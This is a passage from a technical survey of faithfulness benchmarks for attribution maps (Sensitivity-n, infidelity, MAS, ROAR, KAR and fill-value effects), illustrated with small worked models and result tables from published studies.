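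Interaction between features, rather than nonlinearity as such, rules out a map that satisfies Sensitivity-n for every n. The published proof assumes that every nonlinear model has two features whose joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects, which is not quite right. If all three inputs to max(x1, x2, x3) equal 1, removing any one or two of them leaves the output unchanged, so the map (0, 0, 0) fails only at n = 3. In x1² + x2², the features do not interact, and occlusion satisfies Sensitivity-n for every n. Gradient times input does not, because it gives each feature twice its actual effect. The theorem still holds for the five methods taken together.

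### From an equation to a correlation

Since most models have interactions, the benchmark measures how closely the two sides of the equation move together:

1. Choose an input and a set size n, and draw 100 random sets of n features, with every feature equally likely.
2. For each set, add up its attributions and record how far the target score falls when the whole set is replaced by zeros.
3. Compute the Pearson correlation between the 100 sums and the 100 falls. It is 1 if the points lie on a rising straight line, 0 if they show no linear relation and −1 if they lie on a falling line.
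4. Average the correlation over about 1,000 inputs, and repeat for other values of n, from 1 to about 80% of the features.

The result is a curve showing the average correlation at each n. Shanklin and colleagues call the same correlation "faithfulness correlation" in their comparison, and *Rethinking Robustness* (2025) calls it "fidelity". *AttributionLab* (2023) also draws 100 sets per size, but on a network built so that the correct attributions are known.

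In the four-feature example, we can use every set instead of a random sample. For the Shapley map of model A, (3, 3, 2, 1), the six sets of two features give:

| Removed features | Sum of attributions | Fall in score |
|---|---|---|
| x1, x2 | 6 | 6 |
| x1, x3 | 5 | 2 |
| x1, x4 | 4 | 1 |
| x2, x3 | 5 | 2 |
| x2, x4 | 4 | 1 |
| x3, x4 | 3 | 3 |

The sums average 4.5 and the falls average 2.5. To get the correlation, we subtract these averages, multiply the two differences in each row and add up the products:

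(1.5 × 3.5) + (0.5 × −0.5) + (−0.5 × −1.5) + (0.5 × −0.5) + (−0.5 × −1.5) + (−1.5 × 0.5) = 5.5

The squared differences add up to 5.5 for the sums and 17.5 for the falls, so the correlation is 5.5 / √(5.5 × 17.5) = 0.56. The same calculation for the other maps and set sizes gives:

| Model | Map | n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Occlusion | 1.00 | −0.36 | −0.83 |
| A | Shapley | −0.64 | 0.56 | 0.96 |
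| B | True | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| B | False | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

On model A, the better map depends on n, as it did for the handwritten zero. Occlusion is perfect for single features, and the Shapley map is far better for sets of three. At n = 2, the correlation of −0.36 makes occlusion look worse than it is. Occlusion predicts five of the six falls in the score exactly, while the Shapley map predicts only two. Occlusion misses only the pair x1 and x2, for which it predicts 0 and the score falls by 6, and this error is large enough to make the correlation negative.

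On model B, Sensitivity-n distinguishes the true map from the false one at every set size, whereas a degradation test that stops after one removal scores them equally. Because model B has no interactions, changing the set size multiplies the numerator and denominator of the correlation by the same factor, so the false map's correlation is the same at every n.

At n = 4 there is only one possible set, so a correlation cannot be computed. The measured version therefore cannot test completeness, although the exact property includes it. A map that gives every feature the same number also has no score, because all sets of a given size then have the same sum.

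Adding a constant to the whole map also leaves the correlation unchanged. Adding 1 to each attribution in model B's true map gives (7, 1, 3, 2), which wrongly credits x2 and adds up to 13 instead of 9. But the sum for every set of n features rises by exactly n, so the correlation is still 1 at every n. The map (9, 6, 8, 7), which has the same AOPC as the true map, scores 0.93. This is the same score as for (3, 0, 2, 1), which has the correct value for x2.

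### What the curves showed

Ancona and colleagues tested several kinds of network on handwritten digits, small colour photographs, ImageNet and film reviews. Occlusion's correlation started at 1 and fell steadily as n grew in every experiment, though it stayed fairly high for medium-sized sets on simple models. The curves supported the researchers' conclusion from the handwritten zero. The researchers recommend Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and relevance propagation for combined effects. Occlusion is also much slower than these three methods.

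All five methods had almost the maximum correlation at nearly every n on one of the film-review models, a very shallow network. The linearity result explains this, because each word seems to have contributed to the score independently of its context. A second model, an LSTM, had the same accuracy of 87.3% but contained gates that multiply signals together, and on this model DeepLIFT no longer matched Integrated Gradients. Testing only the shallow network would have made the choice of method seem unimportant.

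DeepLIFT was a faster and generally good approximation of Integrated Gradients, but it had trouble with multiplication. Ancona and colleagues illustrate this with the function ReLU(x1 − 1) · ReLU(x2), where ReLU is the rectified linear unit. At x1 = 2 and x2 = 1, the output is 1, but the version of DeepLIFT they tested gives each input an attribution of 1, so the attributions sum to 2.

Relevance propagation failed on networks with sigmoid or softplus units, which output a positive number even when their input is zero. The version in this study multiplies the signal by each unit's output divided by its input. When the input is close to zero, this ratio can become very large, which concentrates the attribution on a few features.

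Ancona and colleagues also conclude from correlations close to 1 that inputs can contain evidence against a class and that the methods can identify it correctly. The correlations don't establish this, because adding a constant to a map can turn its negative values positive without changing the correlation. Their MoRF and LeRF tests on the handwritten zero are better evidence, because removing the pixels with negative attributions raised the target score. On Inception V3, a much larger network for ImageNet photographs, all the gradient-based methods were poor at predicting whether a pixel helped or hurt the class.

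### Single pixels, tiles and segments

Large photographs also make the test less informative. Schulz and colleagues ran it on ResNet-50 and VGG-16 with 1,000 ImageNet images. When they removed single pixels, all the methods scored in the lowest tenth of the scale and were hard to tell apart. When they removed 8×8 tiles instead, the scores rose to about 30% of the scale.

One reason is that removing a single pixel removes little information. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019) argue in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* that removing random pixels is "somewhat meaningless", because the surrounding pixels still show nearly the same thing. A random set of single pixels is also spread thinly over the whole photograph, so every set covers about the same share of the object. The score then falls by similar amounts for each set, and the differences may have more to do with how the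 replaced pixels disturb the network than with what they showed. A tile hides a detail, such as an eye or part of a wheel, and sets of tiles differ more in what they hide.

When the test masked tiles, occlusion with 8×8 patches was perfect for small n, although it had done badly in the same researchers' degradation test. This is not independent evidence that occlusion is accurate, because its attribution for a tile is the fall in score when that tile is missing, and Sensitivity-n at one tile measures the same fall. Schulz and colleagues' own method, the per-sample bottleneck, was best on both networks once the test masked more than about 2,000 pixels. They had tuned its settings on the degradation test, not on Sensitivity-n, so tuning to the benchmark is a less likely explanation for this result.

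Gevaert and colleagues replaced the square tiles with image segments, as in IROF, and called the test Seg-Sensitivity-n. To measure how noisy each version was, they repeated it 100 times on the same 256 images with new random sets each time. They divided the square of the average score by the variance, so a higher ratio means a clearer signal. Segments gave a higher ratio on all eight datasets. The gain was large on the three datasets with 224×224 images and smaller on those with 28×28 or 32×32 images. On the large images, segments also ranked the attribution methods more consistently from one image to the next.

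Sensitivity-n is probably noisy on large images mainly because the correlations are so small. Gevaert and colleagues instead attribute the noise to the number of possible sets, which grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so that 100 sets become an ever poorer sample. But when the true correlation is near zero, an estimate from 100 random sets has an error of about 0.1, whether the image has 800 pixels or 50,000. On large images the correlations are no bigger than this error, so a single-pixel score for one photograph is mostly noise, although an average over 1,000 photographs can still be precise. Using segments instead of single pixels helps because it raises the correlation.

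A more stable score is not necessarily more accurate. Seg-Sensitivity-n cannot measure whether a map highlights the right pixels within a segment. It also gives each segment the average attribution of its pixels instead of their sum, so large and small segments with the same average count equally, even if removing the large one changes the model's output more.

### What random sets miss

Sensitivity-n's random sets cover the whole map, while a MoRF test that stops early covers only the top-ranked features. But random sets are a poor way to check the few features that matter most. For a 224×224 image and n = 1, the test tries 100 of about 50,000 pixels, so it has a 0.2% chance of including the map's top-ranked pixel. A map could be wrong about its ten brightest pixels and its score would barely drop. A degradation test is a better way to check whether those pixels mattered.

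Small random sets also seldom remove both of two features that duplicate each other. A set containing 10% of the features includes both only about 1% of the time, while a set containing 80% includes both about 64% of the time. In model A, one of the six pairs contains both x1 and x2. In a large model with similar duplicates, 100 small sets might never include both, and occlusion would seem accurate even though it gives both features zero. Ancona and colleagues chose features with equal probability to avoid assuming anything about how the features were related, which also lets the test run on any kind of input. But this means the sets are not chosen to include the related features for which individual attributions are most likely to mislead.

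Yeh and colleagues propose removing randomly placed square patches, which removes neighbouring pixels together. This accounts for duplicated information in neighbouring pixels, but not in distant parts of an image, such as two wheels of the same car.

### Squared error instead of correlation

Yeh and colleagues replaced the correlation with the average squared difference between the predicted and the actual change in score, which they called infidelity. For a map φ and a random change I to the input x,

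Infidelity = average of [I·φ − (s(x) − s(x − I))]²

The product I·φ multiplies each feature's change by its attribution and adds up the results. In the four-feature example, I is 1 for every removed feature and 0 for the others, so I·φ is the sum of the removed features' attributions. Lower infidelity is better, and 0 means every prediction is exact. Yeh and colleagues preferred squared error partly because it is easier to optimise. They also wanted to allow changes other than setting features to zero, such as adding noise to the fill value.

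Here is the infidelity of the four maps when every set of n features is equally likely:

| Model | Map | n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 3 | n = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Occlusion | 0 | 6 | 18 | 36 |
| A | Shapley | 4.5 | 6 | 4.5 | 0 |
| B | True | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | False | 6.25 | 12.5 | 18.75 | 25 |

The two maps of model A have the same infidelity at n = 2, although their correlations were −0.36 and 0.56. Occlusion makes one error of 6 and the Shapley map makes four errors of 3, so each map's squared errors add up to 36. Infidelity is also defined at n = 4, where it tests completeness.

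Infidelity also penalises added constants. Adding 1 to every attribution in model B's true map gives an infidelity of 1 for single features and 16 for all four. The map (9, 6, 8, 7) has an infidelity of 29.25 for single features, much worse than the false map's 6.25, although it had a much better correlation than the false map. Which of these two maps is more faithful depends on whether the user wants to know the features' relative or actual effects.

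Squared error is a problem for methods whose attributions are not in the units of the target score. The bottleneck's attributions are in bits, so there is no reason to expect them to add up to a change in a logit. Gevaert and colleagues therefore multiply each map by the factor that minimises its infidelity before comparing methods. This removes differences in units but still penalises an added constant.

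Infidelity also shows how much the winner depends on which changes the test makes. Yeh and colleagues derived a formula for the map with the lowest infidelity, which amounts to a least-squares fit of the changes in score to the changes in the input. Several familiar methods turn out to be special cases, once the map is expressed as contributions where necessary:

| Changes made to the input | Map with the lowest infidelity |
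|---|---|
| One feature at a time set to zero | Occlusion |
| One feature at a time changed by a vanishingly small amount | Gradient |
| The whole input replaced by a reference input | Any complete map, including Integrated Gradients |
| Random sets removed, with weights from the Shapley formula | Shapley value |

An infidelity test that uses one of these kinds of change favours the corresponding method by construction. Yeh and colleagues also used the formula to create new methods, including one that minimises infidelity for square patches. That method should score best on a benchmark that removes square patches, but this would not show that it is better for other purposes. Researchers who report infidelity need to justify their choice of changes.

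### Adding magnitude to a degradation test

Another way to use the size of attributions is to keep the degradation test and add a penalty. In *Attribution Quality Metrics with Magnitude Alignment*, Walker, Simon and colleagues (2024) object that deletion and insertion scores stay the same if one adds a constant to every pixel's attribution. They propose Magnitude Aligned Scoring (MAS), which compares two curves during an ordinary insertion or deletion test. One is the model's probability for the class, rescaled to run between 0 and 1. The other is the share of the map's total absolute attribution that belongs to the pixels restored so far (for insertion) or still present (for deletion). The penalty is the area between the curves, which MAS subtracts from the insertion score and adds to the deletion score, making both worse.

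On model B, removing features in the order of the true map (6, 0, 2, 1) leaves 9, 3, 1, 0 and 0 points of the score, and the remaining attributions add up to the same values. There is therefore no penalty, and the deletion score is 0.29, averaged over the five steps. The map (9, 6, 8, 7) has the same order and the same ordinary deletion score, but a penalty of 0.18 raises its total to 0.47. MAS therefore distinguishes the two maps, which AOPC scores the same.

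Walker and colleagues tested this on ImageNet and on satellite photographs by adding between 5% and 50% of a map's highest value to every pixel. The ordinary scores did not change, while MAS scored between 20 and 28 on their measure of sensitivity. Their main example uses a photograph of a warplane to compare guided backpropagation with a version of Integrated Gradients whose map was noisier. The ordinary insertion score slightly favoured Integrated Gradients, 0.992 to 0.975. MAS subtracted a penalty of 0.183 from Integrated Gradients and 0.067 from guided backpropagation, which reversed the ranking, with Integrated Gradients at 0.809 and guided backpropagation at 0.908.

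Walker and colleagues present this reversal as a correction, but it is worrying because guided backpropagation gives sharp maps that stay similar even when much of the network has random weights. Preferring its clean map may therefore reward appearance over faithfulness. The penalty also assumes that the class probability should rise in step with the attributions. The probability of "car" can be close to 1 once a single wheel is visible, and MAS would then penalize a map that correctly divides the credit among four wheels. Because MAS uses absolute values, it also cannot distinguish evidence for a class from evidence against it.

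MAS also ranked methods more consistently across images. For the deletion version, tested on ImageNet with a ResNet-101 network, agreement between the rankings rose from 0.378 to 0.678, where 1 means the same ranking for every image. But Walker and colleagues deliberately chose three methods whose maps look very different and contain different amounts of noise. A score that penalises noise can rank such maps consistently whether or not the cleanest one is the most faithful.

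## Why does ROAR retrain the model, and what does it find?

Degradation tests and Sensitivity-n both run the original model on inputs with missing features, which it was not trained on. Hooker and colleagues measured how much this matters by replacing a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with a constant colour. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 classifier fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, close to the 0.1% expected from guessing among 1,000 classes. They then trained a new ResNet-50 on photographs altered in the same way, and it reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels therefore still held most of the information needed to classify the photographs, and the original network failed mainly because the images were unfamiliar.

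"A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks" concludes that a model treats a fill value as uninformative only if it has learned to. This argument is strongest when most of the pixels are removed. Removing 90% of them, even in random order, reduces the original network's accuracy almost to chance, so a good attribution map can hardly lower it further. Many degradation tests limit the problem by removing far fewer pixels.

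### The protocol and its cost

ROAR works as follows:

1. Train a model and compute an attribution map for every input in the training set and the test set.
2. In each input, replace the top-ranked share of the features with the fill value. Hooker and colleagues used the mean of each colour channel.
3. Train a new model with the same architecture on the altered training set, starting from random weights.
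4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test set.
5. Repeat the training several times and average the results, then do the same for other shares.

Lower accuracy is better, because it means the map highlighted pixels the new model needed. The result measures an attribution method's performance on a whole dataset and, unlike AOPC, cannot be broken down into scores for single maps.

Hooker and colleagues tested 18 methods built from the gradient, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation. They used ImageNet, Food-101 (photographs of dishes) and Birdsnap (photographs of birds), and removed the top-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels. They also ran the opposite test, keeping only the top-ranked pixels. This required 18 × 3 × 5 × 2 = 540 modified datasets. They trained five networks on each, for a total of 2,700 training runs, 900 of them on versions of ImageNet, which has 1.28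 million training photographs.

Few research groups have enough compute for this. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) compared eight methods at five removal levels with three runs each, and left out ImageNet because it would have needed 120 training runs. Sarpong and Commey consider ROAR one of the more defensible tests of faithfulness but note that researchers have applied it at small scale. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) still ran it on CIFAR-10, whose images are only 32×32 pixels.

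Computing the maps adds to ROAR's running time, because ROAR needs one for every training input, while a degradation test needs them only for a sample of test inputs. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, applied a version of ROAR to text. Integrated Gradients, which needed 50 gradients per text, took about two-thirds of their total computing time. They considered methods such as SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, too computationally demanding to test this way.

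### A synthetic test with 16 features

Hooker and colleagues checked ROAR on artificial data in which they knew which features were informative. Each data point x has 16 features:

x = a·z/10 + d·η + ε/10

The label is 1 if z is positive and 0 otherwise. z, η and ε vary randomly between data points, while a and d are lists of 16 random numbers that stay the same for every data point. Only the first four numbers in a are nonzero, so only the first four features depend on z. All 16 contain the noise η, which is typically about ten times as strong as the signal.

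Hooker and colleagues fitted a linear model and compared the correct feature ranking, a random one and the reverse of the correct one. The reversed ranking first removes the 12 uninformative features, which don't contain z. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as if the ranking were a good one. With retraining, it did not fall until 75% of the features were gone and the informative ones began to be removed. They take this as evidence that researchers can detect a bad ranking with ROAR but not with the test that skips retraining.

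A simpler case with two features, x1 = z/10 + η and x2 = η, suggests another reading of this result. x2 does not depend on the label, but x1 − x2 equals z/10, so a good linear model subtracts x2 to cancel the noise. Replacing x2 with its mean, 0, leaves the model with z/10 + η, and it then predicts the label correctly only about 53% of the time. A test without retraining therefore correctly detects that the model depends on x2.

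The same thing happens with 16 features. The best linear model generally gives weight to the 12 features without z because they help it cancel η. A retrained model doesn't need them, since it can cancel the noise using only the four features that contain z. So the reversed ranking is the worst for finding features that contain z, but the original model did rely on the features that this ranking removes first. The experiment shows that ROAR measures information about the label, which is not always the information the model uses.

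Madsen and colleagues repeated the test using the weights of a linear model as the attribution map. These weights completely describe how the model uses its features, yet the map did worse under ROAR than the correct ranking. They attribute this to redundancy among the four informative features, which all contain the same z.

### Results on photographs

This is the accuracy of the retrained networks after removal of the top-ranked 90% of the pixels. Lower is better.

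| Ranking | ImageNet | Food-101 | Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pixels removed | 76.68 | 84.54 | 66.65 |
| Random | 63.53 | 68.37 | 38.12 |
| Sobel edge filter | 65.94 | 69.58 | 44.33 |
| Gradient | 66.75 | 78.36 | 56.08 |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.20 | 80.87 | 60.30 |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.38 | 75.69 | 59.76 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, on gradients | 11.09 | 8.34 | 12.40 |
| VarGrad, on gradients | 10.41 | 15.69 | 9.23 |

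The three basic methods all did worse than both control rankings. Ordinary SmoothGrad did not help. When Hooker and colleagues applied it to the gradient on Birdsnap and removed 90% of the pixels, the retrained network still reached 65.02% accuracy, nearly as high as with complete photographs. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad lowered accuracy far more than a random ranking did on every dataset. They worked best with the gradient on ImageNet and Food-101 and with guided backpropagation on Birdsnap, where VarGrad brought accuracy down to 5.20%.

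According to the paper's text, the basic methods were worse than random on every dataset and at every removal level, but its figures contain an exception. At 10% removal, guided backpropagation beat the random order on all three datasets, lowering accuracy to 72.29% against 72.65% on ImageNet, 80.06% against 80.66% on Food-101 and 58.47% against 60.11% on Birdsnap. With SmoothGrad added, it also beat the random order at 30%. The differences are mostly small, but the top tenth of a map is what stands out in a heatmap. Guided backpropagation seems to be slightly better than chance at picking informative pixels at the top of its ranking and worse than chance further down.

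A replication by Cai and colleagues supported the overall finding. They tested the gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and STL-10, another set of small photographs. With 90% of the pixels removed, all three methods did worse than a random order. But the methods ranked differently across datasets, with Integrated Gradients first on STL-10 and last on MNIST.

### Negative attributions

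ROAR's treatment of negative attributions partly explains this. If the ranking keeps the signs, ROAR removes the pixels with the most negative attributions last, so only they remain after 90% removal. These pixels often lie on the object.

Suppose wheels are stronger evidence for "lorry" than for "car". In photographs of lorries, the wheels get positive attributions and ROAR removes them. In photographs of cars, they may get negative attributions, because they make "lorry" more likely, and they stay. If so, wheels are visible only in photographs of cars in the altered dataset. The retrained model can learn to predict "car" from wheels, even though they were weak evidence for cars in the original data. Cai and colleagues prove that this kind of removal makes such shared features more informative about the class.

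A feature can be evidence for a class, in that it raises the class's logit, and still get a negative attribution for the class's probability. If a wheel adds 1 to the logit for "car" and 2 to the logit for "lorry", the probability of "car" may fall, and a correct map of that probability would then be negative on the wheel.

Madsen and colleagues saw a similar effect in text. In their example, the word "and" is slightly more common in positive film reviews, so a map marks it as important there but not in negative reviews. Once ROAR has deleted it from the positive reviews, any remaining "and" indicates a negative review. In one of their experiments, accuracy rose slightly when they masked more of the text, and loss of information alone cannot explain that rise.

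With squared attributions, ROAR removes strongly negative pixels along with strongly positive ones, which helps explain why squaring made the basic methods perform slightly better than a random order. Squaring improved guided backpropagation's result at 90% removal by 8.43 percentage points. Hooker and colleagues infer that, for these methods, the size of an attribution may indicate importance better than its sign does.

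On ImageNet, a network trained on only the tenth of pixels that Integrated Gradients ranked highest reached 70.38% accuracy, and one trained on only the lowest-ranked tenth reached 68.20%. Training on a random tenth gave about 63.5%, so informative pixels seem to collect at both ends of the ranking.

But squaring gives only a modest gain, so it cannot explain most of the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad. Hooker and colleagues noticed that these two methods remove whole objects, while the others remove pixels scattered over the image. They left the reason to future work. One possibility is that ROAR favours smooth maps whether or not they describe the model well.

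### Keeping the top-ranked pixels

Keep-and-retrain, or KAR, keeps the top-ranked pixels, replaces the rest and trains a new model. Higher accuracy is better. These are the results on ImageNet with 10% of the pixels left, next to the ROAR results for the same number of pixels:

| Ranking | Top 10% kept (higher is better) | Top 90% removed (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.60 | 63.53 |
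| Sobel edge filter | 65.79 | 65.94 |
| Gradient | 67.63 | 66.75 |
| Integrated Gradients | 70.38 | 68.20 |
| Guided backpropagation | 71.03 | 70.38 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, on gradients | 63.25 | 11.09 |
| VarGrad, on gradients | 53.38 | 10.41 |

Hooker and colleagues preferred ROAR to KAR because they found that KAR separated the methods poorly. In KAR, keeping a random tenth of the pixels already gives 63.60% accuracy, and complete photographs give 76.68%, so even a perfect map could improve on random by only about 13 points. In ROAR, a good map can bring accuracy more than 60 points below random. The ranges differ because photographs are redundant, so a small share of the pixels can hold enough information to classify them, and removing all of that information is hard.

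The KAR results are still meaningful despite their narrow range, and they nearly reverse the ROAR ranking. Guided backpropagation ranks first of these methods in KAR and last in ROAR, and VarGrad does the opposite. The range was also wider on Birdsnap, where keeping a random tenth of the pixels gave 37.24% accuracy and keeping the tenth chosen by Integrated Gradients gave 62.64%. Scattered pixels probably preserve a rough version of the whole photograph, while a compact patch shows one part in detail. That would help scattered maps in KAR and compact ones in ROAR.

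Cai and colleagues argue that KAR is the better test because a map only has to identify enough of the information the model used. To do well in ROAR, it must identify everything in the data that could help with the task, including information the model never used. In their KAR experiments, which kept the top-ranked pixels, Integrated Gradients consistently beat the gradient and SmoothGrad.

They present this consistency as support for KAR, since theory led them to expect Integrated Gradients to win. But if theory could settle which method is best, no benchmark would be needed. In a larger test with a faster version of KAR, Integrated Gradients also did no better than random on Swin-T, a transformer-based network. They suggest that it failed there because it averages gradients along a straight path. For example, it gives both inputs of (x1 − x2)² an attribution of 0 at (1, 1), because their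 effects cancel along the path from (0, 0).

### From the retrained model back to the original

Attribution maps explain the original model, but ROAR measures the accuracy of new models trained after inputs are removed. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this gap but argue that if accuracy falls, the removed inputs were very likely informative to the original model. If accuracy does not fall, either the original model had no use for those inputs or other inputs contain the same information. They test several removal levels because they expect redundancy to show up as a sudden fall in accuracy when the last copy of the information is removed.

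The four-feature example shows where this defence fails. The label always equals x1 and x2, matches x3 75% of the time and matches x4 60% of the time. For simplicity, each map's ranking applies to every input, and the removed features become 0 throughout the data. In a real ROAR test, every input has its own ranking, so the pattern of missing features can itself give away the label. The best accuracy a new model can achieve is:

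| Model | Map | 25% removed | 50% removed | 75% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Occlusion | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| A | Shapley | 100% | 75% | 60% |
| B | True | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| B | False | 100% | 75% | 60% |
| Neither | Average of all 24 orders | 100% | 95.8% | 83.8% |

With the Shapley map of A or the false map of B, ROAR removes x1 first, which doesn't lower accuracy because x2 remains. It then removes x2, leaving only x3 and x4. The new model does best by predicting from x3, which is right 75% of the time. With only x4 left, it is right 60% of the time. With the occlusion map or the true map of B, ROAR leaves x2 until last, so the new model always has a perfect predictor.

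ROAR therefore ranks the false map of model B above the true one. Model B computes 6·x1 + 2·x3 + x4 and never uses x2, but x2 carries information about the target, so a retrained model can learn to use it. The false map scores higher because it assigns importance to x2. AOPC over a full removal and Sensitivity-n both ranked the true map higher because they left model B unchanged.

The true map also does worse than the average order, so losing to a random ranking does not prove that a map is wrong. It gets the same results as the order x4, x3, x2, x1, which removes the most important feature last. With the true map, accuracy stays at 100% until every feature is gone, so the sudden fall that should reveal redundancy comes too late to help.

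A fall in accuracy is not conclusive either. With the false map, accuracy drops to 75% when x1 and x2 are both missing, although model B used only one of them. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* contains a more extreme case, in which the inputs are two independent random bits and the label equals the first. One set of maps correctly ranks highest the bit each model relies on, which is the first bit half of the time. When that bit is removed, a new model reaches 50% accuracy if it was the first bit and 100% if it was the second, an average of 75%. A fixed map that always ranks the first bit highest contains no information about the model, yet it gets a better ROAR score because accuracy falls to 50%. This proves that the inference can fail, but duplicated features like x1 and x2 are a more realistic problem, because a well-trained model would not rely on the useless bit.

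How often duplicates mislead ROAR depends on whether the model uses all of them. Hooker and colleagues say that ROAR is unsuitable for models that select a few features and ignore the rest, such as a single-split decision tree, because a random ranking could beat the best possible one. They recommend masking the ignored inputs before retraining. For model B, this means removing x2 from the data at the start. ROAR then removes x1, x3 and x4 in that order under both the true and false maps, so the true map no longer scores worse than the false one, but the two scores are equal.

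They consider ROAR valid for linear models and deep networks in which every feature contributes. This assumption is reasonable for many linear models. Ordinary training that starts from zero weights would divide the weight equally between x1 and x2, giving a model like 3·x1 + 3·x2 + 2·x3 + x4. The correct map would then be (3, 3, 2, 1), and ROAR would favour it. The assumption is less secure for deep networks because, as Cai and colleagues point out, nothing in machine learning theory guarantees that a trained model uses every relevant feature, or uses each in proportion to its value. The 63.53% accuracy from a random tenth of the pixels shows that photographs contain much duplicated information, but it does not show how much of this the original network used.

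### True to the model or true to the data

Shih, Tien and Karnin (2021) write in *GANMEX* that AOPC measures a particular model, while ROAR is more an indicator of how well a method finds the key features of a dataset. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, show that people can have good reasons to want either. They compared the "interventional" Shapley value, which gives no credit to features the model doesn't use, with the "observational" version, which shares credit among correlated features, as Covert and colleagues' way of removing features does.

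In one experiment, they trained a model to predict whether borrowers would default on a loan. They then replaced each borrower's top-ranked features with their average values and measured how much the predicted risk fell. It fell much more when they used the interventional ranking. A rejected applicant who wants to know what to change needs this kind of ranking, since changing a feature that the bank's model ignores wouldn't affect the prediction.

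In another, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes and trained a model that tends to pick one feature from each correlated group. The observational ranking recovered more of the 40 genes. A biologist choosing genes for further study cares more about the disease than about one particular model, and would not want to miss a gene because the model used a correlated one instead.

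ROAR suits the biologist's purpose better than an auditor's. Someone auditing a deployed model needs to know which inputs that model relies on, and a map can do well on ROAR even when it is wrong about this.

### Recomputing the map after each removal

Madsen and colleagues count a method as faithful to some degree if it beats removing features in random order in ordinary ROAR. If it doesn't, they consider the result inconclusive, because redundancy may have hidden the method's quality.

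Their alternative, Recursive ROAR, computes new maps after each round of removal and retraining. On model B, the true map ranks x1 first, so the first round removes it. The retrained model then has to use x2, so a correct map of that model ranks x2 first, and the next round removes x2. The accuracies become 100%, 75% and 60%, the same as for the false map. On the 16-feature data, Recursive ROAR matched the correct ranking exactly.

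Recomputing the maps also changed conclusions on real data. In a set of long medical records labelled for diabetes, the gradient beat a random order only when Madsen and colleagues recomputed the maps. The records repeat a lot of information, so after the words that mattered to the first model were deleted, the retrained model could still use the repetitions. Removing one word at a time would remove more of these repetitions, but it requires retraining after every word, so they removed 10% of the text per round.

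Recursive ROAR solves the redundancy problem but widens the gap between the original model and the models tested. Only the first set of maps explains the original model, and later sets explain the retrained models that replace it. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that their test measures how faithful a method is for a type of model, not for one trained instance.

### Cheaper alternatives to full retraining

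Several researchers have tried to adapt models to missing features without training a new one for every method and removal level. Cai and colleagues adjust only the original model's final layer, using images that keep the top-ranked pixels. With 10% of the training data and 10% of the usual number of passes through it, this is about 100 times faster than full retraining. Because the layers that extract features do not change, the adjusted model also stays closer to the original and is less able to start using features that it previously ignored.

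*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) fine-tunes the model once on inputs with randomly chosen parts missing, then uses it to test every attribution method. The evaluation never removes a larger share of the input than fine-tuning did, so the amount missing stays within the range the model was trained on. The random masks do not depend on the attributions, so the model cannot learn to infer the label from them. But fine-tuning can change which features the model relies on. If random masks often hid x1, model B would learn to use x2 instead, and the test would no longer evaluate the original model B.

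The gap disappears if the model people use is itself trained on masked inputs. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, fine-tune language models on batches where half the texts are complete and the rest have between 0% and 100% of their words masked at random. They evaluate attribution methods on the same model without retraining. They also compare the model's internal activations on the masked test texts with those on randomly masked texts, to check that the test texts resemble its training inputs. The method requires control over the model's training, so an outside auditor cannot apply it to a model that its developer trained in the ordinary way.

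## Does the value used to replace pixels decide the ranking?

The choice of fill value can reverse a ranking even for a linear model with two inputs. Ancona and colleagues describe a model that predicts how much capital two investments, x1 and x2, will produce in ten years:

Capital = 1.05·x1 + 10·x2

With $100,000 in x1 and $1,000 in x2, the model predicts $115,000. Setting x1 to zero lowers the prediction by $105,000, while setting x2 to zero lowers it by $10,000. But taking one dollar out of x1 lowers it by only $1.05, while taking one dollar out of x2 lowers it by $10. A deletion test, in which a faster fall is better, therefore prefers opposite orders depending on how it alters the inputs:

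| Order | Prediction when each input becomes zero | Prediction when each input loses $1 |
|---|---|---|
| x1, then x2 | 115,000, 10,000, 0 | 115,000, 114,998.95, 114,988.95 |
| x2, then x1 | 115,000, 105,000, 0 | 115,000, 114,990, 114,988.95 |

Both orders are useful, since x1 matters more for explaining where the predicted $115,000 comes from and x2 matters more for deciding where to invest the next dollar. Ancona and colleagues call the first kind of attribution global and the second local.

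Switching from zero to the average value, another common fill, can have the same effect. If the average investor has $99,500 in x1 and $200 in x2, replacing x1 with its average lowers the prediction by $525, and replacing x2 lowers it by $8,000.

### Which maps are optimal for a linear model

In a linear model, replacing a feature's value x with a fill value r lowers the score by w(x − r), where w is the feature's weight. The best order for a deletion test therefore removes the features with the largest w(x − r) first. Integrated Gradients returns these values if its reference input equals the fill value, so on a linear model the test favours methods whose reference input matches its fill.

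Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, state two propositions about linear models. They define the deletion score as the sum of the model's outputs over all the steps, so a lower score is better.

- If the fill is zero, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and RISE are optimal.
- If the test instead adds random noise between 0 and 1 to each selected feature, the gradient and SmoothGrad are optimal.

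The proposition about zero fill is correct. A feature removed at step i stays missing for the rest of the test, so its contribution wx is absent from d − i + 1 of the d outputs. The sum of the outputs is therefore lowest when the features with the largest contributions are removed first, and all four methods do this because they rank features by wx. The proof in the appendix drops a minus sign but reaches the right conclusion.

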